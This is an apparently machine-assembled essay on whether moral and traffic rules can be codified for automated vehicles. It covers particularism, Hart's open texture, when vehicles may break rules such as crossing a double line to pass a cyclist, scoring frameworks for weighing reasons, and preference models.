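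Stopping to let a pedestrian cross is considerate on a narrow street, but on a road with two lanes in each direction it could get the pedestrian killed, because a driver in the next lane may not see them step out from in front of the stopped car. Reasons for belief can also depend on context. A flashing indicator is normally a reason to expect a car to turn, but not if it has been flashing for the last two miles. Particularists think it would be strange if moral reasons had a different logic from all other reasons.

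They extend this even to virtues. It may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but on their view that is no reason to do it. A milder case is letting in a driver who has used the hard shoulder to skip a queue. A particularist could say that courtesy counts for nothing here, while a generalist could say that it counts but that fairness to the rest of the queue outweighs it. In a planner, the particularist would give courtesy a weight of zero, and the generalist would give it a positive weight smaller than that of fairness. This difference would affect the vehicle's choice only when the other considerations were almost balanced.

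The ADC studies give the first premise some support, since keeping a rule affected people's ratings differently in different stories. But the second premise does not follow from the first, because the variation may itself follow a rule. Rule 129, for example, lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a slow bicycle. Generalists make the same point about holism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016).

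### Exceptions without end

The best-known source for the second premise is McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argues that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would eventually be a situation where "a mechanical application of the rules" seemed wrong. For example, an exception for fallen branches would need its own exception if the branch had brought down a power cable, and that exception would need another if an electrician had cut the power and was waving traffic through.

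McDowell also rejects fixed rankings of concerns, including separate rankings for different types of situation. If he is right, no rulebook could match good judgment in every case. He thinks a good person sees one fact about a situation as the important one, and this fact can silence other considerations instead of outweighing them. A driver who sees a cyclist fall does not weigh the cyclist's injuries against a 17-second delay, because the delay no longer counts as a reason. A vehicle's planner can imitate this by strictly ranking safety above progress. On McDowell's view, however, which considerations silence others also depends on the case.

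He spends much of his argument disputing the assumption that anyone who judges consistently must be following a formula. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000. The pupil then continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that this is the same procedure. Nothing in the earlier answers ruled this out. Even in arithmetic, our confidence that people will continue as we do rests on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing.

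This is a good reply to anyone who thinks judgment without a formula must be arbitrary, but it does not show that no formula could match good judgment. McDowell rests that claim on Aristotle's remark that moral generalisations hold only for the most part, and on the reader's sense that any code would eventually go wrong.

Taken literally, the second premise is probably false for a vehicle. A one-megapixel camera with 256 shades of grey can produce 256^1,000,000 different images, a finite number with about 2.4 million digits. In principle, a finite table of rules could list the best response to every possible sequence of sensor readings on a trip. Philosophers on both sides agree that such a list would not amount to moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. A vehicle could drive well without an explanation, but the table would be too long for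 anyone to write.

The premise should therefore be that no rules that people could write or a machine could learn would settle every case. This revised premise is still plausible, but it is partly a claim about technology, so philosophers cannot establish it by reflecting on morality alone.

### Vehicles in the park and reasonable care

Legal language has a similar problem. In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty about borderline cases "open texture".

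He gives two causes. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly undecided. The people who banned vehicles chose quiet over cars, but they did not consider whether quiet mattered more than children playing with toy cars. Rule 129 has the same kind of gap, because its list of exceptions does not include a mobility scooter at 8 mph. An engineer could add mobility scooters to the list, but would then be deciding something the drafters left open.

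Hart supports the argument less than McDowell does. He meant the example partly as a defence of rules. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering legal realists who, in his view, had exaggerated the law's uncertainty by concentrating on its hardest cases. Hart thinks that in unclear cases someone has to choose between reasonable options. If so, a planner that stays behind the scooter has not missed the correct answer, because there wasn't one yet.

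Lon Fuller's reply to Hart poses a harder problem for a planner. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but it is not clear that Hart's rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without considering its purpose. Similarly, roadworkers may place cones that lead traffic across an old solid line, and an automated vehicle could recognise the line perfectly and still be wrong to stay behind it.

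Lawmakers often deal with such uncertainty by using a standard instead of a rule. A rule states in advance what people must do, such as stop at a red light. A standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves them to work out what the situation requires, and a court may later correct them. Hart thinks that rules work well where few circumstances would change our view of an act, or where people mainly need a shared convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. What counts as reasonable care varies too much to be fixed by a rule. Stopping, looking and listening is usually a sensible precaution that causes little inconvenience, but the delay could do serious harm if the car is taking someone who is bleeding to death to hospital.

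A planner cannot follow a standard until someone turns it into a calculation, as RSS does when it converts the duty of care into a minimum gap. The resulting rule is predictable, and other drivers and regulators can check it. But the engineer has to decide in advance, "in the dark" as Hart puts it, questions that a court would decide after learning the facts. A manufacturer can reduce this problem by revising its software after each surprising case, much as courts develop a standard through precedents, but the revision comes too late to help a cyclist involved in the first such case.

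### Reasons that always count

The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a compromise in 1930. He listed several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not causing harm. Each always counts in favour of an action, but another duty may outweigh it. In the cyclist example, the danger to the cyclist, the law and the passenger's appointment would all count, even if one outweighed the others.

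Ross saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do when duties conflict. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* therefore describes him as a generalist about prima facie duties but apparently a particularist about overall duty. An engineer could take the terms of a cost function from his theory, but not their weights. His theory implies that the first premise is false, since each duty always counts in the same direction, but that most of the second is true.

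A planner still has to combine the separate reasons into a decision. Philosophers call this step a combinatorial function. It takes all the reasons in a situation as input and gives the rightness or wrongness of each action as output. A weighted sum is a simple example. According to the philosopher Selim Berker, particularists must deny that any finite formula could express the function. He objects that without a general account of how a consideration contributes to the verdict, it is hard to say what "counts in favour" means. The objection challenges particularism, but it doesn't provide the formula that an engineer needs.

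Particularists also doubt that Ross's duties always count. If someone promises not to keep their next three promises, it is far from clear that this promise gives them a reason to break the next one. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, answers that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. Stopping for the pedestrian matters only because of its effects on the pedestrian, whose safety counts in the same direction on both roads. Crisp finds it hard to see how some principles could vary, such as the principle that causing an animal to suffer always counts against an action. A driver who hits a deer to avoid a worse accident still has a reason to regret hitting it.

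This reply is convincing for ordinary driving, where harm and danger almost always count against an action. But a planner measures speeds, gaps and positions, not harm directly, and whether these count for or against an action depends on the situation. Driving slowly, for example, is careful outside a school but dangerous when joining a motorway. Crisp's answer therefore favours planners that estimate the risk in each situation over those that reward particular manoeuvres, though estimating that risk then becomes the difficulty.

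### Unstated conditions

Other generalists say that a reason seems to count for an act in one case and against it in another only because its description is incomplete. On their view, a promise is a reason to act unless the act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by threats. With enough conditions, the principle would hold in every case. "Let the pedestrian cross" would become "let the pedestrian cross if drivers in the other lanes can see them and no one behind is about to overtake".

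Dancy and other particularists raise two objections. The first is that the longer principle is no longer a reason. Visibility in the next lane enables the pedestrian's wish to cross to count in favour of stopping, but is not itself a reason to stop. The complete list of conditions is more like a guarantee that it contains a reason. An engineer can accept this objection, because a guarantee is what software needs. The second objection, which is more serious for a planner, is that nobody has shown where the list of conditions ends.

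Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that the list of morally relevant considerations, and of conditions affecting them, must be finite. A wise person can reliably judge a wide range of new cases, and they think this would be impossible if the list were endless or the items on it did not work in regular ways. Some critics reply that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles. Others say that practical wisdom may be more limited than this and can fail in completely new circumstances. Even if McKeever and Ridge are right that a complete list exists, an engineer would still have to find it.

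Richard Holton proposes a shorter solution: add "and that's it" to each principle. Crossing a solid line is wrong if the driver crosses it and that's it, meaning that no other principle overrides this one. This allows every correct verdict to follow from some principle, even if no finite set of principles covers them all. Defeasible logic works similarly, except that software applies the general rule whenever it finds no exception among those it has stored. It would therefore wrongly apply the rule at the fallen branch, where an exception exists but hasn't been stored.

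### A small, engineered world

Roads are simpler than life in general. Authorities standardise signs and markings, drivers need licences, and most manoeuvres involve only a few kinds of road user. Hart writes that rules could settle everything if the world had a finite number of features, and lawmakers knew all of them and every way they could combine. He calls this "a world fit for 'mechanical' jurisprudence" and says ours is plainly not like it. An operator can still move some way towards it by limiting a vehicle to mapped streets and good weather.

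This makes the problem smaller, but the number of combinations still grows quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the line is solid or a cyclist is ahead, can combine in 1,024 ways, and 30 can combine in more than a billion. Rules do not have to list every combination, since most features leave most decisions unchanged, but engineers have to know which combinations are exceptions.

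Drivers also meet situations that nobody planned for. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) doubts that driving in a large city is easier than telling soldiers from civilians. His examples include a police officer directing traffic in place of the lights, and whether it is appropriate to exceed the speed limit by 10%. Engineers can write a rule for the officer, but speeding is harder because many drivers think the answer depends on the road, the traffic and the reason for hurrying.

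Anyone who relies on this reply gives up the claim that rules can capture moral judgment in general, and claims only that rules can do well enough on certain roads, with some safe response for everything else. The response usually proposed is to slow down and stop, but that also takes judgment, since a stopped vehicle can block an ambulance or sit on a level crossing.

### Learning without stating the rules

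Philosophical Disquisitions criticises Purves and colleagues for ignoring machine learning, in which a system infers its own principles from many examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Many driving systems already learn this way. Learning can also help with context, as when Sun and colleagues trained a model to pick out the rules relevant to a scene.

McDowell's account of moral education seems to support this reply. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and says something about why, without stating a complete principle, and the pupil then handles new cases correctly. McDowell doubts that the pupil has guessed a universal formula. If people can learn judgment from examples, perhaps a network can too.

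He would answer that the pupil already shares much with the teacher, including human nature and a way of life. A neural network starts with much less, although it may be trained on millions of examples instead of a few. It can behave like the pupil who reached 1000, matching every human driver in its training data and then continuing in a way that no human driver would. Its developers can test it on more cases, but that only moves the point at which it might diverge.

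This reply may defeat the revised second premise, since a machine may be able to learn much that people cannot write down. Some researchers also claim that people's choices in driving simulators fit a simple model, which would make the task easier still, at least for the situations they simulated. But on this reply, engineers may be unable to state the rules their vehicle follows. A regulator could then not approve the rules by reading them and would have to rely on the vehicle's behaviour in tests.

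### Three ways to miss what matters

When a vehicle misjudges a situation, critics may be tempted to blame the limits of rules. The cause may be something else. Suppose that a ball rolls into the road between two parked cars. An attentive driver slows down because a child may be running after it, but the vehicle keeps its speed. That could happen for three reasons:

- **The vehicle does not perceive the ball.** Low sun blinds the camera, for example, and the other sensors miss it.
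- **The vehicle perceives the ball but does not represent why it matters.** The software records a small, soft object that is safe to drive over, and nothing in it connects balls with children.
- **The vehicle represents the danger but weighs it wrongly.** The software predicts a 2% chance that a child will follow. If a collision costs 40 points and braking costs 1, the expected cost of carrying on is 0.8 points, so the vehicle doesn't brake.

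Each failure needs a different remedy. Raising the penalty for a collision to 60 points would bring the expected penalty to 1.2 and make the last vehicle brake, but it would not help a vehicle that had missed the ball or classed it as harmless. Better cameras would help only a vehicle that had missed the ball.

An engineer can often tell the failures apart in simulation. If the vehicle slows down once the simulator gives the planner the ball's true position and type, the fault was in perception. If the planner assigns every trajectory the same cost with and without the ball, it does not represent the danger. If the costs change but the vehicle still doesn't slow down, the weights are probably wrong. The test is less informative for a network that turns images directly into trajectories, because the network may have no separate number for the danger. An engineer would then struggle to tell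 whether the network fails to represent the danger or gives it too little weight.

The codifiability argument concerns features that nobody thought to include and weights that should change with the situation. It does not apply to an undetected ball. The deer is an example of an omitted feature, because the braking formula left out animals, no matter how clearly the sensors detected them.

Purves and colleagues divide mistakes a little differently. A machine makes an empirical mistake when it fails to detect a relevant fact, a moral mistake when it fails to use the right moral judgment, and a practical mistake when it carries out a sound decision badly, for example by reacting too late. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Their moral mistakes include both overlooking a consideration and giving one the wrong weight, which an engineer has to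 distinguish.

### Right conduct without right reasons

Purves and colleagues also object that even a machine that never chose wrongly could not act for the right reasons. Dombrovszki quotes their example of a sociopathic soldier who fights in a just war and obeys the rules about whom he may attack, but is unmoved by the harm he causes. They say that anyone troubled by sending this soldier to war should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

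They think driverless cars are different, because the cars have a peaceful purpose and seldom make life-and-death decisions. They would still want any machine that makes such decisions to meet a high standard. Dombrovszki finds the distinction weak and objects that they overlook the intentions of the machines' developers.

Philosophical Disquisitions tests the objection by comparing a soldier with sound moral judgment who chooses the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that has no moral judgment and chooses the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer the soldier. Cyclists would have even less reason to prefer a caring driver who passed too close 20% of the time to a vehicle that cannot care but did so only 5% of the time. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that machines that cannot act for wrong reasons are morally preferable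 to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. A vehicle that cannot be angry will likewise never pass a cyclist closely to punish them.

Motives affect the value of some actions. Dombrovszki repeats an example in which someone gives Mary flowers, either to cheer her up or only to make her boyfriend jealous. The gift is generous only in the first case. A cyclist may likewise appreciate a driver who waits out of kindness. But the cyclist mainly needs an overtaking vehicle to leave enough space and keep to a moderate speed, and it can do both without caring about the cyclist.

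A person's reasons also help predict what they will do next. A driver who leaves room out of concern for cyclists will probably still do so at night on an otherwise empty road, while one who does it to impress a passenger may not. Engineers can test directly whether an automated vehicle leaves room under those conditions.

The reasons of the people who set the weights are harder to dismiss. For example, the liability incentive Himmelreich describes could lead a manufacturer to program its vehicles to drive less carefully in poor areas. A cyclist there would be in more danger because of the manufacturer's reasons, even though the vehicle had none of its own.

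## Deciding when a rule should be broken

Nobody can list every exception to a traffic rule in advance, so an automated vehicle will sometimes face situations where obeying a rule is more dangerous than breaking it. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, ask how it should decide what to do. They start with exceeding the speed limit and driving onto the pavement, both of which careful human drivers sometimes do. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law, had asked about both in a public consultation. It received 178 responses from carmakers, police forces, charities, private individuals and others.

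### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Some respondents wanted no speeding at all. They argued that speed limits reflect reaction times and the energy of a crash, and that any tolerance would become the real limit. Human drivers get some leeway because older speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses, but neither reason applies to a machine that measures its speed continuously. These respondents also rejected the usual example of justified speeding, a driver who speeds up to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrives. In their view, that driver should not have pulled out, or should drop back.

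Others would allow speeding in such a case, and some suggested limiting it to five or ten seconds. Some also wanted vehicles to keep up with faster traffic, because a slow car can frustrate other drivers into overtaking dangerously. They did not support speeding just because a passenger asked.

An overtaking vehicle can usually drop back, but not if the driver behind has already closed the gap. A vehicle programmed never to exceed the speed limit would then be stuck in the path of an oncoming car, even though it could have accelerated clear.

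Driving on a footpath is an offence under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, but the Act excuses drivers who can prove they did it to save a life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Respondents' support for letting an automated vehicle mount the pavement fell as the purpose became less serious. A majority would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed to make way for an emergency vehicle. About a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority said it should never be allowed, because children or people with poor sight or hearing might not get out of the way.

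### Why not strict compliance or a special code

Reed and colleagues reject strict compliance because it does not always minimise harm, and because traffic law relies on discretion. Someone who drives at the speed limit in bad weather can still be guilty of careless driving. The police also use discretion, and they never see most minor offences. An automated vehicle records every one, so a rule that people tolerate because it is loosely enforced could become much stricter when applied to a machine.

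A special traffic code for machines would have to state when a vehicle may speed or mount the pavement, and the respondents disagreed about even these two cases. It would also have to describe emergencies in advance, even though they are by nature unexpected. Reed and colleagues don't expect machine learning to solve these problems. Collisions are rare in training data, and a system that copies decisions does not learn the values behind them, so it can't justify its decisions in court.

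They propose an ethical goal function instead, a formula that scores each action according to what a society values, with safety as the main goal. To choose a speed, the vehicle would estimate the risk of each option from the road, the weather and the traffic. It would pick the highest-scoring speed, even if it exceeded the limit. Legislators would enact the function after public consultation and tests in simulation, and would update it as evidence accumulated. Countries could set different values, so a car might switch functions at a border. Passengers could not alter the function, but manufacturers could make one car sportier or more comfortable than another.

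The advantage of a goal function over a list of exceptions is that it gives a score in every situation, including those that nobody foresaw. But the score reflects only what somebody put into the formula. A function with no term for animals would ignore a deer, just as the German braking formula did. So the objection that nobody can foresee everything applies to a goal function as well as to a special code. People who disagree about mounting the pavement would probably also disagree about the function's weights.

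In 2021, Reed and colleagues noted that no legislator had yet provided such a function. Leon Kester, one of those colleagues, later co-wrote the study that estimated such weights from students' choices.

### Recommendation 4

Three of the five authors had also helped to write *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), the report of an expert group that advised the European Commission. Its Recommendation 4 treats traffic rules as a means to road safety, not an end in themselves. Where compliance would be less safe, the group offers policymakers three options:

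- change the rule so that the vehicle can act safely without breaking it
- have the vehicle hand control to a human, who decides whether to break the rule
- let the vehicle break the rule if it can explain why, and leave the courts to decide whether safety justified it

Britain's Rule 129 is already an example of the first option, since it lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a slow bicycle. Engineers can write such exceptions into software. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which the ban on crossing a solid line has a layer of exceptions, such as carefully passing a stalled vehicle. Monitoring software can then tell a justified crossing from an unjustified one.

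The expert group acknowledges that the second option works only if the human has enough time and information. It cites a simulator study in which the automation failed just before a curve, drivers had two seconds to react, and none of them kept the car on the road. A slow bicycle leaves much more time, but a robotaxi has no driver, so a remote operator would have to decide.

The third option is the most flexible, but a court can judge a violation only after it happens. The group also asks researchers to study whether a machine can weigh one norm against another.

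Recommendation 4 excludes comfort and efficiency as reasons for breaking a rule, so the passenger's meeting could not justify crossing the double line. The cyclist's safety might justify it if the car were following dangerously close, but the car could fix that legally by dropping back. Under this recommendation, the car should therefore stay behind the cyclist unless the law contains an exception.

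### Asking experts which reasons matter

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio was the expert group's rapporteur and summarises its work in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*. In 2018, he and Van den Hoven had published a theory of "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics of those weapons feared that a machine could kill unlawfully and nobody would be responsible.

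The theory sets two conditions, neither of which needs a person at the controls. The tracing condition requires that responsibility be traceable to a suitably informed person. The tracking condition requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant reasons of the humans involved. A car that follows a cyclist the same way whether the cyclist is relaxed or frightened does not track the cyclist's reasons, even if following happens to be the right choice.

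To apply the tracking condition, an engineer has to know which reasons are relevant. To find out, Suryana and colleagues asked 35 specialists for interviews, and 18 agreed. They chose the specialists for their expertise or found them through other participants. Twelve of the 18 were academics and six worked in industry. All but one were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, according to the list of participants.

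The researchers first asked experts what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reasons. Ten were safety, legal compliance, social legitimacy, fairness, efficiency, comfort, public acceptance, local norms, the environment and interaction with other road users. The other three were constant monitoring of the road, the driver's alertness and handing over control. Five of the categories each came from a single expert.

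Then the experts watched a video of the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines. The researchers asked what the road users *would* do next and why, not what the vehicle *should* do. Those who expected the vehicle to follow the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. The paper identifies six who expected it to overtake, but five of them imagined a human driver taking over, which is impossible in a vehicle without a driver.

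Some experts also volunteered an opinion on what the vehicle should do. Six said it should overtake, because waiting could hold up traffic, make the cyclist uncomfortable, frustrate the passenger or increase emissions. Only the one legal expert said it should follow the cyclist. Experts cited safety for both options, since one saw overtaking as risky and another thought holding up traffic was the greater risk.

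From these answers, Suryana and colleagues derive three principles:

1. The vehicle must always put safety first.
2. If strict compliance gets in the way of legitimate values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, the vehicle should do what is practical, provided that safety is fully maintained.
3. Compliance remains the default, but carefully limited exceptions may be justified when a rule conflicts with more important values.

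The second principle contradicts Recommendation 4, which rules out comfort and efficiency as justifications. It also depends on what "fully maintained" means. Driving in the opposite lane nearly always adds some risk, so on a literal reading the principle would almost never allow the car to cross. On a looser reading, someone has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable.

Eighteen hand-picked experts are enough to show that informed people take a reason seriously, so the list of categories is useful. They are too few and too similar to show how widely people share a reason, or which should take priority when reasons conflict. Eleven gave no explicit view on what the car should do. The paper also presents one of the six who favoured overtaking as an advocate of strict rule-following. The researchers acknowledge possible regional bias and call for tests in other cultures and driving situations.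 They also suggest adding regulators and insurers. Cyclists would be another obvious addition.

### A supervisor that watches the planner

In the cyclist simulation, Suryana and colleagues turned three reasons into scores between 0 and 1. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to arrive quickly, and the cyclist wants to feel safe and comfortable. Each score is 1 until the car passes a threshold, and then it falls exponentially:

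policymaker = e^(−0.2*x*)

driver = e^(−0.2(*t* − 10))

cyclist = e^(−0.2(8 − *d*)) · e^(−0.2(*s* − 5))

Here *x* is how many metres the car is over the centre line, *t* is the number of seconds it has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist, *d* is its distance from the cyclist in metres, and *s* is the number of seconds it has spent within 8 metres. The second part of the cyclist's score applies only after five seconds. The supervision paper prints the distance term with the wrong sign, so the cyclist's score would rise as the car came closer, but a companion paper has the correct version.

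At each step, the supervisor calculates the scores and triggers replanning if any is below 0.7. The planner can then lower the penalty for entering the forbidden lane and search again. In the run without a supervisor, the policymaker's score stayed at 1 while the driver's fell almost to zero.

A score with this shape drops below 0.7 when the car is 1.8 seconds or 1.8 metres past a threshold. For the driver, that means 11.8 seconds of close following, which is roughly the 11.5 seconds after which the simulated car replanned. For the cyclist, it means any distance under 6.2 metres. No car can leave that much room when overtaking on an ordinary two-lane road, so the cyclist's score would drop below 0.7 on every pass, and a supervisor that followed its rule exactly would trigger a new plan while the car was beside the bicycle.

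The alarm also doesn't determine how the car should respond. If the cyclist's score falls because the car is too close, the car could drop back, but lowering the penalty for using the opposite lane encourages it to overtake. The researchers say that the alarm signals a conflict without resolving it, and they leave open how the planner should choose between alternatives.

The most serious omission is a score for the oncoming driver, whom the double line exists largely to protect. The policymaker's score is a poor substitute because it depends only on how far the car is over the line, so it would be the same on a straight road as just before a blind bend.

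### Scoring the alternatives

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, take up the choice that the supervisor leaves open. Once a score has fallen below 0.7, their program compares four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. It averages each person's score over the whole trajectory and combines the averages:

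*S* = *B* · (*w*P · policymaker + *w*D · driver + *w*C · cyclist)

The weights add up to 1. *B* is a "balance function" that equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anybody's weight is zero. It is meant to stop an engineer from ignoring someone completely.

The simulated road was 7 metres wide, with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h and no oncoming traffic. With equal weights, the small-gap pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. More weight on the cyclist favoured the large-gap pass, while more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could switch the choice.

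It is surprising that a system with a score for the cyclist's safety preferred the closest pass. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that a trajectory lasts 20 seconds and the car spends three of them beside the cyclist. It can pass at 1 metre, with half a metre of the car over the line, or at 2 metres, with a metre and a half over the line. If we ignore the approach, the average scores are:

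| Trajectory | Cyclist | Policymaker |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at 1 metre | 0.887 | 0.986 |
| Pass at 2 metres | 0.895 | 0.961 |

The cyclist gains only 0.008 from doubling the gap, while the policymaker loses 0.025. The car therefore passes at 1 metre unless the weight given to the cyclist is at least about three times the weight given to the policymaker.

This is partly because averaging dilutes three frightening seconds with 17 calm ones. The cyclist's score also changes too little at close range. It falls by 0.18 when the car moves from 8 metres away to 7, but by only 0.05 when it moves from 2 metres to 1, although the last metre is by far the most dangerous. A score based on the worst moment, with a steep drop below about 1.5 metres, would probably reverse the result.

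The three scores also decline at the same rate, 0.2, so one metre over the line lowers the policymaker's score as much as one second beyond the limit of the driver's patience lowers the driver's score. Nothing in the interviews supports this equivalence, and it would change if distance were measured in feet while the rate stayed at 0.2.

The balance function does not help with any of this, because it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number. That can't change their order unless the number is zero, in which case they all tie. An engineer can use the function to spot lopsided weights, but still has to choose the weights. Suryana and colleagues say their framework does not prescribe the right ones. They also accept that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing, while their formula scores it by degree.

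The researchers chose the scores on behalf of the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker, based partly on earlier studies of real behaviour. They could test these scores against data they already have. In a later part of the interviews, the experts watched an overtaking manoeuvre, imagined being each of these people in turn, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the vehicle considered that person's intentions at seven moments. The interview paper leaves those ratings for future work. Asking real cyclists would be a better test than asking experts to imagine being one.

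An engineer could also describe the reasons in words and let a language model weigh them. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) gave versions of an older model, GPT-4.1, an image of the cyclist scene, the relevant speeds and distances, and the thirteen categories of reasons as a written policy. The reasons made the model more likely to overtake, though it responded unevenly to changes in the situation. However, the researchers had first selected the model and prompt style that most often chose overtaking, which partly built in the agreement with the experts. The paper treats overtaking as the experts' answer because a "clear majority" recommended it, but only six of the 18 explicitly did so in the interviews.

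### When every vehicle makes the same exception

A supervisor's threshold, like a planner's weights, applies to a whole fleet. In the invented example of 200,000 encounters with a slow cyclist, the driver's score would trigger a new plan after about 12 seconds each time. The car would then cross whenever the planner found a clear path, so the rule "do not cross" would in effect become "do not cross for the first 12 seconds".

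If the planner assesses a bend incorrectly, every vehicle in the fleet may repeat the mistake on every trip until somebody notices, whereas after one human driver misjudges a bend, the next may still judge it correctly.

The expert group wants vehicles to record their violations so that others can analyse and justify them. Such a log could keep exceptions from becoming routine. If vehicles often crossed the same line, the road authority could repaint it if crossing was nearly always safe, or the manufacturer could remove the exception if crossings led to near misses. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also describes regulators' powers to restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations and speeds when public safety requires it. But all these measures work only after a pattern has appeared.

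Other road users also need to predict what the vehicle will do. Reed and colleagues argue that breaking a rule when others expect compliance might itself count as inconsiderate driving. But compliance does not guarantee predictability. They cite a study by Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be hit from behind. Goodall suggests that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions contributed to this.

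Other road users can predict some exceptions more easily than others. Rule 129 depends on the bicycle's speed and whether the road is clear, which the cyclist and an oncoming driver can judge at least roughly, but the supervisor's decision depends on a clock inside the car. A cyclist can't know that the driver's score is about to fall below 0.7, and an oncoming driver coming around the bend has no reason to expect a car on the wrong side of a double line. So exceptions based on facts everyone can see would be safer.

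### The case for strict compliance

A traffic rule can reflect information that a vehicle lacks. The authority that painted the double line may have known about a hidden dip, a concealed driveway or a history of crashes. The vehicle detects an empty lane and estimates a low risk, but its estimate is least reliable where its view is limited, and authorities often paint double lines in those places. A driver who defers to the line uses the authority's knowledge as well as their own.

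If a rule should rarely be broken, even software with good judgment would make many wrong exceptions. Suppose that breaking the rule is correct in 20 of every 1,000 encounters, and that the software judges correctly in 95% of those encounters and in 95% of the rest. It would break the rule correctly 19 times and wrongly 49 times, so most of its violations would be mistakes.

Current systems may judge much less well than that. Jian and colleagues monitored 20 automated vehicles from research institutions during a national competition in China, held on real roads with simulated traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. The researchers suspect that many systems represent other road users as physical objects but not who has priority. These were not commercial robotaxis, but a system that doesn't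 recognise an ambulance's priority can't decide when to mount the pavement to let it pass.

The people who write the exceptions would also often profit from making them generous, because manufacturers sell faster journeys, while cyclists and oncoming drivers would bear much of the risk. A rule enacted by a legislature at least went through a process in which those road users had a say. If a rule is bad, strict compliance makes the problem visible, because queues form behind cyclists and people complain to someone who can change it. Software that quietly breaks the rule removes that pressure for change, while human drivers remain bound by the rule.

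These arguments are convincing in the case of crossing a double line to pass a cyclist. Obeying the rule added a delay of 17 seconds in the simulation, and a longer delay would still be worth accepting to keep the opposite lane predictable. The arguments also count against speeding to keep up with traffic. The second principle from the interviews would allow exceptions in both cases, but the stricter Recommendation 4 seems right.

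These arguments are much weaker in an emergency. The calculation with 49 mistakes counts all errors equally, but driving slowly onto an empty pavement by mistake may harm nobody, while failing to do so when necessary could kill a child in the road. A legislature also cannot fix a bad rule in the second before a collision. British law excuses drivers who mount the pavement to save a life, so even a vehicle that complied strictly with the law would need some way to recognise an emergency.

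## Learning moral preferences from human choices

All the methods described so far require someone to write down a weight, a threshold or an exception. An engineer can instead show people pairs of options, such as two ways of passing a cyclist, record which one they choose, and fit a formula, called a preference model, that predicts their choices. The planner then uses this model to score its own options.

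### Turning choices into scores

A widely used preference model is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score *R* and predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*A − *R*B))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73% of people prefer A, and if A scores two points higher, 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

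Suppose that 73 out of 100 people prefer a wide pass to following the cyclist, and 60 out of 100 prefer following to a close pass. The formula turns these results into leads of 0.99 and 0.41 points. If a close pass scores 0, following scores 0.41 and a wide pass scores 1.40. The model then predicts that 80% would prefer a wide pass to a close one, although nobody was asked to compare the two. If the real figure were 95%, no three scores could match all the results, and a single scale would be too simple.

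A planner also has to score trajectories that nobody has compared. The engineer therefore usually makes *R* a weighted sum of measurable features, such as passing clearance, delay and time spent across the line, and fits the weights to people's choices. As with the earlier formulas, someone has to choose the features.

The scores also measure how widely people agree on a preference, not how important it is. If 99 out of 100 people prefer a car that doesn't honk at the cyclist, not honking gets a lead of 4.6 points. If only 60 out of 100 prefer a slower route that is slightly safer, safety gets a lead of 0.41. A planner that added these up would treat not honking as eleven times as important as safety. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make the same point about a system for allocating kidneys. If people prefer a young patient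 to an old one 90% of the time, they don't necessarily value the young patient nine times as much.

### A value-of-life scale from a driving simulator

Much of the early work on vehicles used crash dilemmas. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes an Osnabrück University experiment in which 105 people sat in a virtual car that could change lanes but not brake. An obstacle blocked each of the two lanes, and participants chose which one to hit. The 17 possible obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. Participants had four seconds to decide in some drives and one second in others.

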